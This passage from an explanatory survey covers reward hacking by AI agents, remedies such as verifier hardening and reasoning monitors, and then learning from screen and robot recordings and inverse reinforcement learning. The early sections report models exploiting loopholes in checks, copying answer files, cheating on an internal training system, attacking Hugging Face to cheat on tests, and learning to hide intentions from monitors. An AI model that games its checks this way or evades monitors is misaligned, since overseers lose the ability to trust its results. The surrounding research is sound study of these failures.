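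The most telling comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example answers, used an exploit in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%. Thaman treats this comparison as observational because the models differ in all their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. Two Claude 4.5 models had a rate of 0% on the standard tasks, so a high rate isn't inevitable in a capable model. On harder versions with the same loopholes, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Those increases are too small to mean much alone, but the pattern is clear across all 13 models, none of which had a lower rate on the harder versions.

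*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that, in four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, which included a sales assistant that could reach its quota by logging invalid sales. The effect may have been larger on coding tasks because the models' training had included many maths and coding problems. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither involved clicking through a graphical interface.

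### Remedies

The usual precaution is to keep the policy close to a reference policy whose behaviour is already acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* proves that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty for divergence gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In Gao's experiments, however, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it helped no more than stopping training earlier would have. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew with divergence at every checkpoint they measured, so gentler training only delayed them. A tight limit also prevents the agent from learning much that is new, which is a serious drawback if the starting policy succeeds 17% of the time.

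A hard gate withholds the whole reward if an essential condition fails. Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates for crucial facts but give no training results. A gate on the headline figure wouldn't have stopped the agent that copied the answer file, because the copied figure was correct. Their remedy for copying is to recompute the results from the agent's submitted work and look for signs that it read the answers. Luo and colleagues tried a gate on the drawer task that gave no reward if any other drawer moved. It failed because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers and lost their reward too.

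A gentler correction worked much better. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered new images, and had Robometer score them. In these images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% before, and did the task about as often. The method needs a simulator that can move the objects back. In the flight example, it would require undoing every change except the booking.

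Ensembles combine several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest score, so that an exploit has to work on all of them. Luo and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues (2024) that used ensembles to train more cautiously where the feedback was uncertain. In Luo and colleagues' own results, however, combining RoboReward and Robometer would not have separated successes from attempts on the wrong drawer, because RoboReward gave both the same average score, 0.95, and Robometer's two averages were nearly equal. The AI judges of computer-use recordings also tended to make the same mistakes.

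RARM has a confidence gate that withholds reward for doubtful matches with a demonstration. It sets the gate's threshold by comparing parts of that demonstration with one another. In two simulated tasks, the robot learned less well when Yang and colleagues removed the gate or made it too strict. With the standard gate, the simulated arm succeeded 79% of the time after they pushed it 10 cm off course mid-attempt, compared with 35% for a robot trained with Robometer. But gating can filter out only low-confidence mistakes.

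Designers can also repair the verifier itself. Thaman's repairs, which included restricting access to files and checking each step, reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss of successful work. In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this kind of repair for command-line tasks. Their system first moves the verifier to a separate machine and copies over only the files it needs to check. Then it repeats a loop:

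1. One AI model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a second model repairs the weakness.
3. The system checks that known honest solutions still pass and that a fresh agent can still solve the task.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the repairs on 102 tasks, and three stronger models then tried to cheat. The table gives the share of cheating attempts that succeeded.

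| Attacker | Before repair | After repair | After repair, attacker can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

The honest success rate changed by no more than about two percentage points. These are large improvements, but the last column suggests that much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the check works. The attackers were also models prompted to cheat. A policy in training gets thousands of attempts and a reward after each one, so it might learn something about the check without reading it.

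Developers can also look for exploits in the agent's written reasoning. In Thaman's study, 72% of exploit runs by models with visible reasoning included an explicit justification, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the other 28%. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) warns against making such a monitor part of the reward, because models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

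### Ordinary debugging or a growing problem

Many of these cases look like ordinary software bugs. Somebody notices strange behaviour, finds the loophole and closes it. Giving the evaluators better depth cues fixed the case of the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, and adding one style check ended the code trick in Gaia2. In guidance on cheating in AI evaluations from late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly treats a loophole as a fault in the measurement, whether or not the model had enough information to identify the solution as unwanted, and holds the task designer responsible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which also describes the robot hand, raises more concern about cases where the evaluator is another machine, because two learned systems can end up colluding to raise the reward.

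In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, Rogero argues that repairs won't keep up with new exploits. The report describes exploits that have become more elaborate as models improved. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that its agents had used to fetch answers from GitHub, the agents tried others. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, until it crashed in July 2026. The company closed the loopholes and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system. They then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

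Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether stronger models cheat more often. Two studies in the report found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third found that more capable models cheated less.

The debugging view is right about exploits that somebody has found. Zeng's results suggest that today's models can close many loopholes before stronger models arrive. But in Zeng's loop, which runs on a computer, a judge can detect a successful cheat by comparing the files with the task. In a kitchen, people may not notice the exploit. The drawer robot's reward and success rate both rose, and Luo and colleagues discovered the wrong-drawer errors only because their simulator recorded every drawer's position.

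## Learning actions from recordings

Programmed checks, sensors and reward models all have faults that training can exploit. A machine could instead learn by copying people, who are often recorded doing tasks such as booking flights and loading dishwashers. Copying doesn't use a reward, so the machine has none to hack.

The standard way to imitate demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which needs examples that pair each observation with the action that followed, such as a screenshot and a click. These examples are expensive to collect. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of 22,000 labelled computer tasks that took six months and more than $32,000 to collect. The internet has millions of hours of tutorials and screen recordings, but they don't include a log of key presses and mouse clicks. Learning from observation means learning from such recordings without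 that log.

### Filling in the missing actions

The usual method has three steps:

1. A small group of people use a computer while software logs every key press and mouse movement. Engineers train an inverse dynamics model on these logs to work out, from the video, which action the person took.
2. The inverse dynamics model goes through a much larger collection of ordinary videos and adds its best guess at each action.
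3. Engineers train a policy on those videos by behaviour cloning, treating the guesses as if they were true.

Training the inverse dynamics model minimises

−Σₜ log p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

where aₜ is the logged action at step t, o₁ to o_T are all the frames of the recording, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct action. Training the policy minimises

−Σₜ log π(âₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where âₜ is the guessed action and π is the probability that the policy gives to it. Like Robometer's preference loss, both losses shrink as the model gives the right answer a higher probability.

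The two formulas differ mainly in the last frame they include. The inverse dynamics model can use frames from after the action, while the policy has only those up to the present. If the word "Boston" appears in the destination box, the inverse dynamics model can infer that the person typed it. The policy has to predict the typing beforehand, which requires some idea of where the person wants to go. So the inverse dynamics model needs far less data than the policy, and after training on a small labelled set, it can label a large unlabelled one.

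*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) introduced an early method for learning actions from recordings in simulated tasks. The agent first acted at random and recorded what each action did. From these records it learned an inverse dynamics model, p(a | s, s′), which gives the probability that action a had led from state s to state s′. It used this model to infer the actions in an expert's demonstration, then trained a policy to imitate them. The agent could also try out the new policy, use the results to improve the inverse dynamics model, and infer the demonstration's actions again.

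Random exploration is the weak point of this design, as it was for the early web agents. An agent that never reaches an airline's payment page can't learn what the actions there look like. Four years later, a team at OpenAI avoided the problem by hiring people to produce the labelled recordings.

### Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) chose the video game Minecraft for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* because it is open-ended and players have posted a huge number of videos of it. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and took 20 actions per second. Even chopping a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts.

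For Video PreTraining (VPT), contractors played Minecraft for 1,962 hours while software logged their actions. An inverse dynamics model, trained on this data to infer actions from video, identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it hadn't trained on. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, filtered from 270,000 hours. In a smaller experiment, training the inverse dynamics model on more than about 100 hours of contractor data made little difference to the final policy.

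The cloned policy could chop trees, turn the logs into planks, swim, and hunt animals. But it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building a house, it could also make wooden and stone tools.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for each item it obtained along the way. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward, while one that started from a cloned policy refined on videos of the early game made the pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts. The researchers still had to write the reward themselves, which was easy in Minecraft because it is clear whether the agent has an item.

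### YouTube tutorials

Computer tutorials are harder to label than Minecraft videos because the actions are more varied and a small detail can matter. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) divides the labelling between two models. One finds each action in a video and classifies it as a click, drag, scroll, key press or typing. The other adds details such as where a click landed. OpenAI's GPT-5 then writes a short reason for each step, using the screen before and after it and what the presenter said around that time.

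This process produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on these steps, then on a smaller set of clean demonstrations by people. It completed 15.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 9.3% for a model trained only on the clean demonstrations and 13.3% for one trained with half the video data. The videos helped, although these scores are far below the 90% that today's leading agents reach.

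They helped despite many wrong labels. On a held-out set of recordings, the first model found 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. Reviewers judged the second model's output correct for 65.8% of 500 actions from unfamiliar YouTube videos. A manual check suggested that the first model finds about 70% of the actions in such videos. If so, fewer than half of the actions get a correct label.

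Song and colleagues collected the labelled examples for their inverse dynamics model without human annotators. A program browsed live web pages and recorded about 600,000 of its own actions, with the screen before and after each. The model then labelled the actions in 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 applications. For comparison, the researchers labelled the same videos with TongUI, an earlier method that prompts an existing computer-use agent, UI-TARS, to infer the actions. On test examples, the inverse dynamics model was right 91.7% of the time and TongUI 72.3%.

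| Labels used in training | Qwen2.5-VL on OSWorld-Verified | UI-TARS on OSWorld-Verified | UI-TARS on Windows tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.9% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| TongUI | 5.4% | 23.8% | 12.9% |
| Inverse dynamics model | 13.0% | 31.1% | 24.0% |

Bad labels can therefore be worse than having no labels. They still helped Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that could barely operate a computer, but they harmed UI-TARS, which was in effect learning from its own guesses.

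The 91.7% probably overstates the model's accuracy on real tutorials. The test examples came from the same automated web browsing as the training data, while many of the tutorials show desktop programs for design or audio. The model also compares only two neighbouring frames and has no separate label for keyboard shortcuts. When a presenter copies text with a shortcut, the screen may not change, and the evidence of copying appears only when they paste the text somewhere else.

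### FDM-1

The largest attempt so far is FDM-1, which Standard Intelligence introduced in February 2026 in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. Contractors supplied 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings, about 20 times as many as OpenAI had for Minecraft. Standard Intelligence used them to train an inverse dynamics model that could label a collection of 11 million hours, then trained FDM-1 on part of that collection.

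Most computer-use agents work from occasional screenshots. FDM-1 takes in continuous video at 30 frames per second and predicts the next key press or mouse movement, so it can attempt actions that depend on smooth motion, such as shaping an object in 3D design software. Its video encoder makes this practical by compressing about 1 hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, which its developer estimates is 50 times more efficient than the previous best.

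Its inverse dynamics model also takes in many frames at once. It first labels the actions it can predict most confidently, then uses those labels to help label the rest. For example, if a whole paragraph suddenly appears in an email, the model can infer that the person pasted it, then use earlier frames to find when they copied it.

Standard Intelligence tested its guessed action labels by training one set of models on them and another on contractors' logged actions. It ran each saved version of the models 5,000 times on each internal task. The models trained on guessed labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, operating interface controls and remembering symbols. They improved more slowly at typing and remembering words, probably because of labelling errors. The comparison is incomplete because the company stopped the training runs on contractor data early, when those runs began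 to repeat data.

The other evidence is mostly demonstrations. FDM-1 made a gear in the design program Blender and found a bug in a mock banking app. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it used the arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco. In a test of which key a driver would press next (left, right or neither), it started at 50% accuracy, well above a version without the video training. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also proposes desktop recordings, especially of games, as a cheap substitute for data from physical robots.

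None of this measures how well FDM-1 does what a user asks. The company published no result on OSWorld or any other public benchmark, no success rate for tasks given as written instructions, and no direct count of labelling errors on internet videos. It also didn't report how often the car needed help, and a demonstration of one gear doesn't show how many attempts failed. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announced $75 million in funding, predicts superhuman performance on general computer tasks but adds no measurements.

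### A hand is not a gripper

The person in a screen recording uses a keyboard and mouse, as the agent does, so the agent can perform the key presses inferred from the recording. But a video of a person loading a dishwasher contains no motor commands that a robot could copy directly. An inverse dynamics model trained on the robot's own movements may also be useless for labelling the movements of a human hand.

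One solution is to convert the person's movements into movements the robot can make. Software estimates the position of the person's wrist and fingers in each frame, then calculates joint angles that would put the robot's hand in a similar position. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, describes EgoVLA, a system that learns from first-person video this way and then trains on a few demonstrations with the robot. Another system, EgoMimic, uses a robot arm chosen to move more like a human one.

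The translation often fails because human and robot bodies are too different. A person can hook two cups with three fingers, while a gripper with two flat jaws has to lift them one at a time. *EgoWAM* (2026) found that adding human movements to a robot's training can make the robot perform worse if it can't carry them out. It instead trains the policy to predict how the scene will change as well as which action to take. The cup ends up in the rack whether a hand or a gripper puts it there, so what the policy learns about the scene transfers more easily. With large amounts of everyday human video, this improved the robot's performance more consistently than copying actions alone.

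Force is a harder problem because cameras don't measure it, so no translation from video to robot actions can recover it. The robot has to learn how hard to squeeze from its own sensors or from demonstrations recorded with equipment that measures force.

### Actions without names

Another approach avoids translating the movements at all. A latent action is a code that stands for whatever changed between two frames. One network, E, compares an earlier frame oₜ with a later one oₜ₊ₙ and chooses the closest code z from a short list. A second network, D, has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. In its simplest form, training minimises

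‖oₜ₊ₙ − D(oₜ, z)‖²

which is the squared difference between the real frame and the reconstruction. If the list has only eight codes, z can't describe the whole picture, so the networks have to use it for the most important changes. One code might come to mean "the hand moves left" and another "the fingers close", without anyone naming them.

*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) trains a policy to predict these codes from demonstrations, then uses a small amount of practice to learn which real action corresponds to each code. LAPA (2024) applies a similar idea to robots. It learns the codes from video, trains a vision-language model to predict them from an image and an instruction, then trains that model on a small set of robot demonstrations to produce motor commands. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) builds on LAPA,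 using frames about one second apart.

The largest change in the picture may have nothing to do with the action. If a hand closes around a cup while someone walks past in the background, the walker changes thousands of pixels and the fingers only a few hundred, so encoding the walker's movement reduces the reconstruction error more. On a computer, a moving advertisement could similarly outweigh the ticking of a box. In both cases, the policy would learn to predict the irrelevant movement instead of the action.

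Nikulin and colleagues tested this in 2025 on simulated robots with moving backgrounds and other distractions. An existing latent-action method performed poorly, but adding the true actions for 2.5% of the data improved the final policies' performance 4.2-fold on average. Comparing image features instead of raw pixels, as *Disentangled Robot Learning* does, may also reduce the problem. But if a small set of real labels helps this much, latent actions lose some of their main advantage over the original three-step method.

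### Results with human video

The survey of first-person video describes R3M, which used human video only to train the part of the system that processes images. This raised robots' success by more than 20% over training from scratch.

More recent work uses the videos to teach the actions themselves. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots on both robot data and human recordings. The human recordings nearly doubled performance in situations that only they covered when the earlier training included enough varied robot data, but helped much less when that data had little variety. In one task, people demonstrated a rule for sorting eggs that the robot data didn't include. More varied robot data alone didn't teach the robot the rule, but adding the human demonstrations improved its sorting considerably.

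EgoScale, a 2026 NVIDIA project, trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements, then on a smaller set of matched human and robot recordings. On a robot hand with 22 independently moving joints, the average success rate was 54% higher than without the human video. The model's errors in predicting human movements fell steadily as the amount of video grew.

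Both projects still needed robot data. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that human video is most useful to a robot that has already had broad training. Neither project used arbitrary cooking videos from the internet. First-person recordings with tracked hands are much easier to translate into robot movements than a video of someone at a sink filmed from behind.

### Small mistakes in long tasks

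A cloned policy learns from situations the demonstrator reached. If it makes a mistake, it may enter a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. An agent booking the flight might close the fare window by accident, and few tutorials show how to reopen it.

Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and in the worst case never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

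εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε at 1%, the limit is about 13 spoiled steps in a 50-step task and about 50 in a 100-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the limit. Ross and Bagnell published the classic bound of this kind in 2010, and it became a standard argument against relying on behaviour cloning alone.

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the argument is too pessimistic for many tasks. They measured the error over a whole trajectory instead of at each step. If the total reward for an attempt stays within a fixed range and the policy network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. For example, if the reward is 1 for booking a flight and 0 otherwise, a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most 1, however many clicks the booking takes.

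Long tasks are still hard, because the chance of an attempt without mistakes falls with every extra step. The new result is about how much data it takes to make the policy more accurate, and longer tasks may involve more behaviour to learn. The result also assumes that the training data contains the demonstrator's real actions. When a third of the labels have the wrong details, more data can teach the policy the wrong actions more reliably.

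Long recordings may help a policy recover from mistakes. When Lu and colleagues raised the step limit on OSWorld-Verified from 20 to 50, the model trained on videos improved from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the one trained without them stayed at 9.3%. They attribute the improvement to the length of the video demonstrations, which average 39 steps, and to the model's ability to correct its mistakes. However, the gain is only about six tasks.

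### What the camera didn't record

Demonstrators often know things that don't appear in the video. One traveller chooses a nonstop flight because she once missed a connection, while another takes the cheapest fare because he is paying for it himself. If 30% of the travellers in the recordings choose the nonstop and nothing on the screen explains why, the cloned policy will choose it about 30% of the time, whatever its user prefers.

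Narration can supply some of the missing reasons, because tutorial presenters usually explain what they are doing. In VideoAgentTrek, GPT-5 draws on that speech to write the reasons, but it is also given the action, the resulting screen and a minute of later speech. It can therefore invent a plausible motive or include information that the agent wouldn't have at that point in the task.

Recordings also contain mistakes, and behaviour cloning gives a wrong click as much weight as a right one. If many presenters leave the marketing box ticked when they book, the policy learns to leave it ticked too. Copying can reproduce people's careless habits and shortcuts, although, unlike a faulty reward, it doesn't create an incentive to find new ways of cheating.

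Filtering can improve the quality of recordings. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started with descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and kept 4.16 million videos. Expert ratings of sampled videos rose from 1.22 before filtering to 4.45 after it, on a five-point scale. However, the filter scored only the first minute of each video, for relevance, clear instruction and picture quality, so a video could pass even if it ended with a value in the wrong spreadsheet cell.

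Tutorials, like most robot datasets, also include few failed attempts. The policy gets many examples of good bookings but no direct information about which deviations from them are harmless and which are serious. For example, the recordings don't directly show that a wrong departure date is worse than a different font size in the calendar entry.

### How far copying can go

A policy that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would be about as good as they are, mistakes included. The Minecraft policy was far worse than the contractors until it had further training, so for now, falling short of the demonstrators is often a bigger problem than being limited to their level.

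A policy can sometimes outperform the average demonstrator. If three demonstrators each choose the right button 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority choice is right about 90% of the time. A policy that always takes the most likely action can gain accuracy in the same way. This doesn't work when the demonstrators all make the same mistake, and it won't produce a method that none of them used.

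Practice with a reward can improve an agent beyond what it learned from recordings. After reinforcement learning, the Minecraft agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of attempts and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. It made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for people.

### From copying to following instructions

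A policy that continues a recording convincingly may still be unable to do what someone asks. Baker and colleagues couldn't give their original Minecraft policy a task, because it predicted actions only from what had already happened in the game. When they added the captions from the videos, it became only weakly steerable. Xiong and colleagues measured a similar problem in newer computer-use agents. They extracted 12.7 million trajectories from the videos, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead of an inverse dynamics model, and gave each one a written instruction. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Mimo-VL and tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks:

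| Training | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 16.4% |
| Videos only | 6.0% |
| Curated demonstrations only | 23.3% |
| Videos, then curated demonstrations | 31.9% |

The videos helped only when combined with the curated demonstrations. Training on the videos alone made the model worse, even though every trajectory came with an instruction. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers, but the model also did much worse on tests of single actions. Adding the videos to the curated demonstrations raised the OSWorld score only from 10.4% to 12.3%. Most of the improvement came from a relatively small amount of clean data, since the curated stage used about 15 billion tokens, compared with 200 billion for the videos.

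VideoAgentTrek also needed a second stage with human demonstrations. FDM-1 is further from following instructions, because it didn't start from a language model. The company included transcripts in its training data partly to prepare for later instruction training, but hasn't reported how well that works.

Developers can also start with a model that already follows instructions and let it consult a video while it works. Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 labelled tutorials that matched its task, and its OSWorld-Verified score rose from 21.8% to 24.3%. Randomly chosen tutorials made no difference, and neither did relevant frames without the actions. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides tutorials into short segments and chooses the most useful one for each step. This method worked better than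 written tutorials.

For the flight request, a tutorial can teach an agent where the "refundable" filter is and how to add a calendar entry. To book the right flight, the agent also has to compare that day's fares, respect this user's preferences, notice if the payment fails, and stop once it has booked one ticket. Its developers can collect demonstrations of all these things, but they still need a verifier to find out whether the agent does them reliably.

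## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Engineers can also use a recording of a person doing a task to infer what the person was trying to achieve, then express that goal as a reward. The machine practises until it finds its own way to achieve the goal, rather than copying the person's movements. A robot whose gripper can't hook two cups with three fingers, as a person can, could still learn to fill the dishwasher.

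Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be the best choice. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. The observed behaviour is the only evidence, whereas inverse reward design works backwards from a reward that somebody wrote.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

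Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are compatible with a given policy. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives their condition for a reward that depends only on the state. The policy π is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability that an action leads from s to s′, and the sums run over all possible next states. V(s′) is the return the demonstrator would collect from s′ onward under the reward being considered. The condition means that no other action would give a higher average V(s′).

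Suppose a video shows someone wiping crumbs off a table with a cloth, and the clip ends with the last stroke. At least four rewards would explain it:

| Possible reward | What a robot might do with it elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1 for every second that the table is clean | Wipe the table when it is dirty |
| 1 for every stroke of the cloth | Keep wiping a clean table |
| 1 for every second that the camera shows no crumbs | Put a tray on top of the crumbs |
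| 0 whatever happens | Anything at all |

A reward of 0 always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then 0. Ng and Russell saw having so many solutions as a key difficulty and proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude the useless answer in the last row, but they only choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. The video contains no evidence about whether the person cared about the crumbs or the strokes.

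Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly how much remains open. They assumed a demonstrator who usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one, with a probability that falls as the loss grows. Every reward that fits such a policy then has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where λ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are, γ is the discount rate, and v can be any function of the state. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, this leaves one free number for each state. A model of the table with 1,000 states would leave 1,000 numbers undetermined, however long the person wiped.

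The terms with v have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they don't change the best policy in the kitchen where the person was filmed. But they contain that kitchen's probabilities P, so they may no longer cancel out for a robot whose arm moves the cloth differently, and can then change its best policy.

More varied observations help narrow down the reward. If the same person walks past a clean table without wiping it, for example, the reward for strokes no longer fits. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the researcher knows how often the demonstrator takes each action in every state, which a few dozen clips don't show.

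### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The proof also assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes in a known way. Suppose a person wipes around a fruit bowl and leaves crumbs underneath it. If the researcher assumes the person is perfectly rational, they must conclude that the person wanted the crumbs to stay there, and a robot trained on the inferred reward would avoid removing them.

The researcher could instead assume that the person forgot about the bowl. Any explanation of behaviour combines a reward with a way of pursuing it, and many combinations produce the same wiping. For example, the person might want a dirty table but always choose the worst action for that goal. This explanation fits the person's behaviour in every kitchen as well as the sensible one does, so watching the person in more kitchens can't rule it out.

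In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its preferences. Researchers also have to assume something about which actions are mistakes. Most methods that learn rewards from video avoid this problem by using only good demonstrations, and then look for a signal that is easy to compute from the frames.

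### Matching the demonstrator's transitions

One such signal is how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstration. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, trained a network called a discriminator to distinguish the two. It receives a pair of consecutive states, s and s′, and outputs D(s, s′), which should be near 1 for the agent's transitions and near 0 for the demonstrator's. Training solves

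min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, s′)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

where E_π averages over the agent's transitions and E_demo over the demonstrator's. The agent's reward is −log D(s, s′). A transition with D at 0.9 earns about 0.1, while one with D at 0.1 earns 2.3. As the agent improves, the discriminator trains on its new behaviour and the reward changes.

This method, GAIfO, never infers actions, because it considers only their effect on the environment. Torabi and colleagues compared it with their earlier method, which infers the missing actions and copies them. GAIfO did much better in simulations of a hopping leg and a walking figure. They suggest that the copying agent strayed from the demonstration early on, before it could stand properly, and so never learned to walk. GAIfO can correct such errors because it practises with its own policy. It performed about as well as a similar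 method that also had the demonstrator's actions. However, copying also worked very well for balancing a double pendulum.

When it had only camera images, an agent trained with GAIfO performed worse than the expert but matched an agent that also learned from images and was trained on the true reward. So in those tasks, learning from images may have limited performance more than using an inferred reward did.

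The comparison also included a reward for being in the same position as the demonstrator at the same moment. This reward failed even on the double pendulum, perhaps because the agent had to match the demonstrator's timing, although the task only required keeping the pendulum upright. Yang and colleagues, who developed RARM, found that two rewards based on direct similarity to a demonstration struggled with long robot tasks. They attributed this to differences in speed, pauses and corrections. GAIfO doesn't compare clock times, but a difference in pace can still affect its reward. A robot that wipes at half the person's speed moves the cloth half as far between frames, and the discriminator can use that difference to tell the robot from the person.

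The discriminator can also use any other difference between the person's demonstration and the robot's attempts. If the person wiped the table in daylight and the robot practises at night, the discriminator can tell them apart by the lighting alone, and the robot earns little reward however well it wipes. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, observed a related failure in another discriminator method, which performed much worse when one discriminator had to cover many tasks, possibly because the discriminator labelled every frame from the current task as the agent's.

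If the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's, the robot may also be unable to reproduce some of the demonstrated transitions. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, lists the assumption that the robot can reproduce them all as one of the main limitations of earlier work. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (October 2026) proposes using the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions it can make, and weighting the transitions by that estimate when training the discriminator.

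### Distance to the goal across different bodies

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid comparing movements. A person and a gripper may put pens in a cup in different ways, but both pass through some of the same stages, such as having the first pen in the cup.

XIRL learns to recognise those stages by matching frames between videos. A network φ turns each frame into a list of numbers. Training takes frame t of one video, finds the most similar point in a second video, then finds the frame of the first video most similar to that point. If this round trip ends at frame μ, the loss is (μ − t)². A trip that starts at frame 30 and ends at frame 34 has a loss of 16. Nobody has to label the stages, and the videos can run at different speeds.

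The reward is the negative squared distance to the goal:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here g is the average of φ over the last frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale. The reward is negative at the start and approaches 0 as the scene looks closer to finished.

The main experiment was a two-dimensional sweeping game in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a zone. The agent's body was a short, medium or long stick, or a round body with a gripper. The long stick could sweep up everything at once, while the gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long on average. The researchers learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three of these bodies, then used it to train the fourth. Whichever body they left out, XIRL worked better than the other learned rewards. They also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object. They did not train a real robot,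 but a simulated robot arm learned the task with less practice than it needed with a simple reward for success.

XIRL bases its reward on how close the scene looks to finished. In one failed attempt, a robot arm crashed into a drawer instead of opening it, but still earned partial reward for moving towards it. Zakka and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the arm gets some guidance before its first success. But nothing in the reward showed that the crash was a mistake. Similarly, a robot meant to clear crumbs off a table could get full reward for sweeping them onto the floor if the camera showed only the tabletop.

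Flaws in the final frames also carry over into the goal. If a third of the videos stopped with crumbs still on the table, those frames would be part of the average. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studied this problem using demonstrations that sometimes fail.

### Likelihood under a video model

Escontrela and colleagues trained a model to predict the next frame of expert videos, then rewarded an agent for making those predictions come true. Their method, VIPER, uses the reward

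rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ) + β·eₜ

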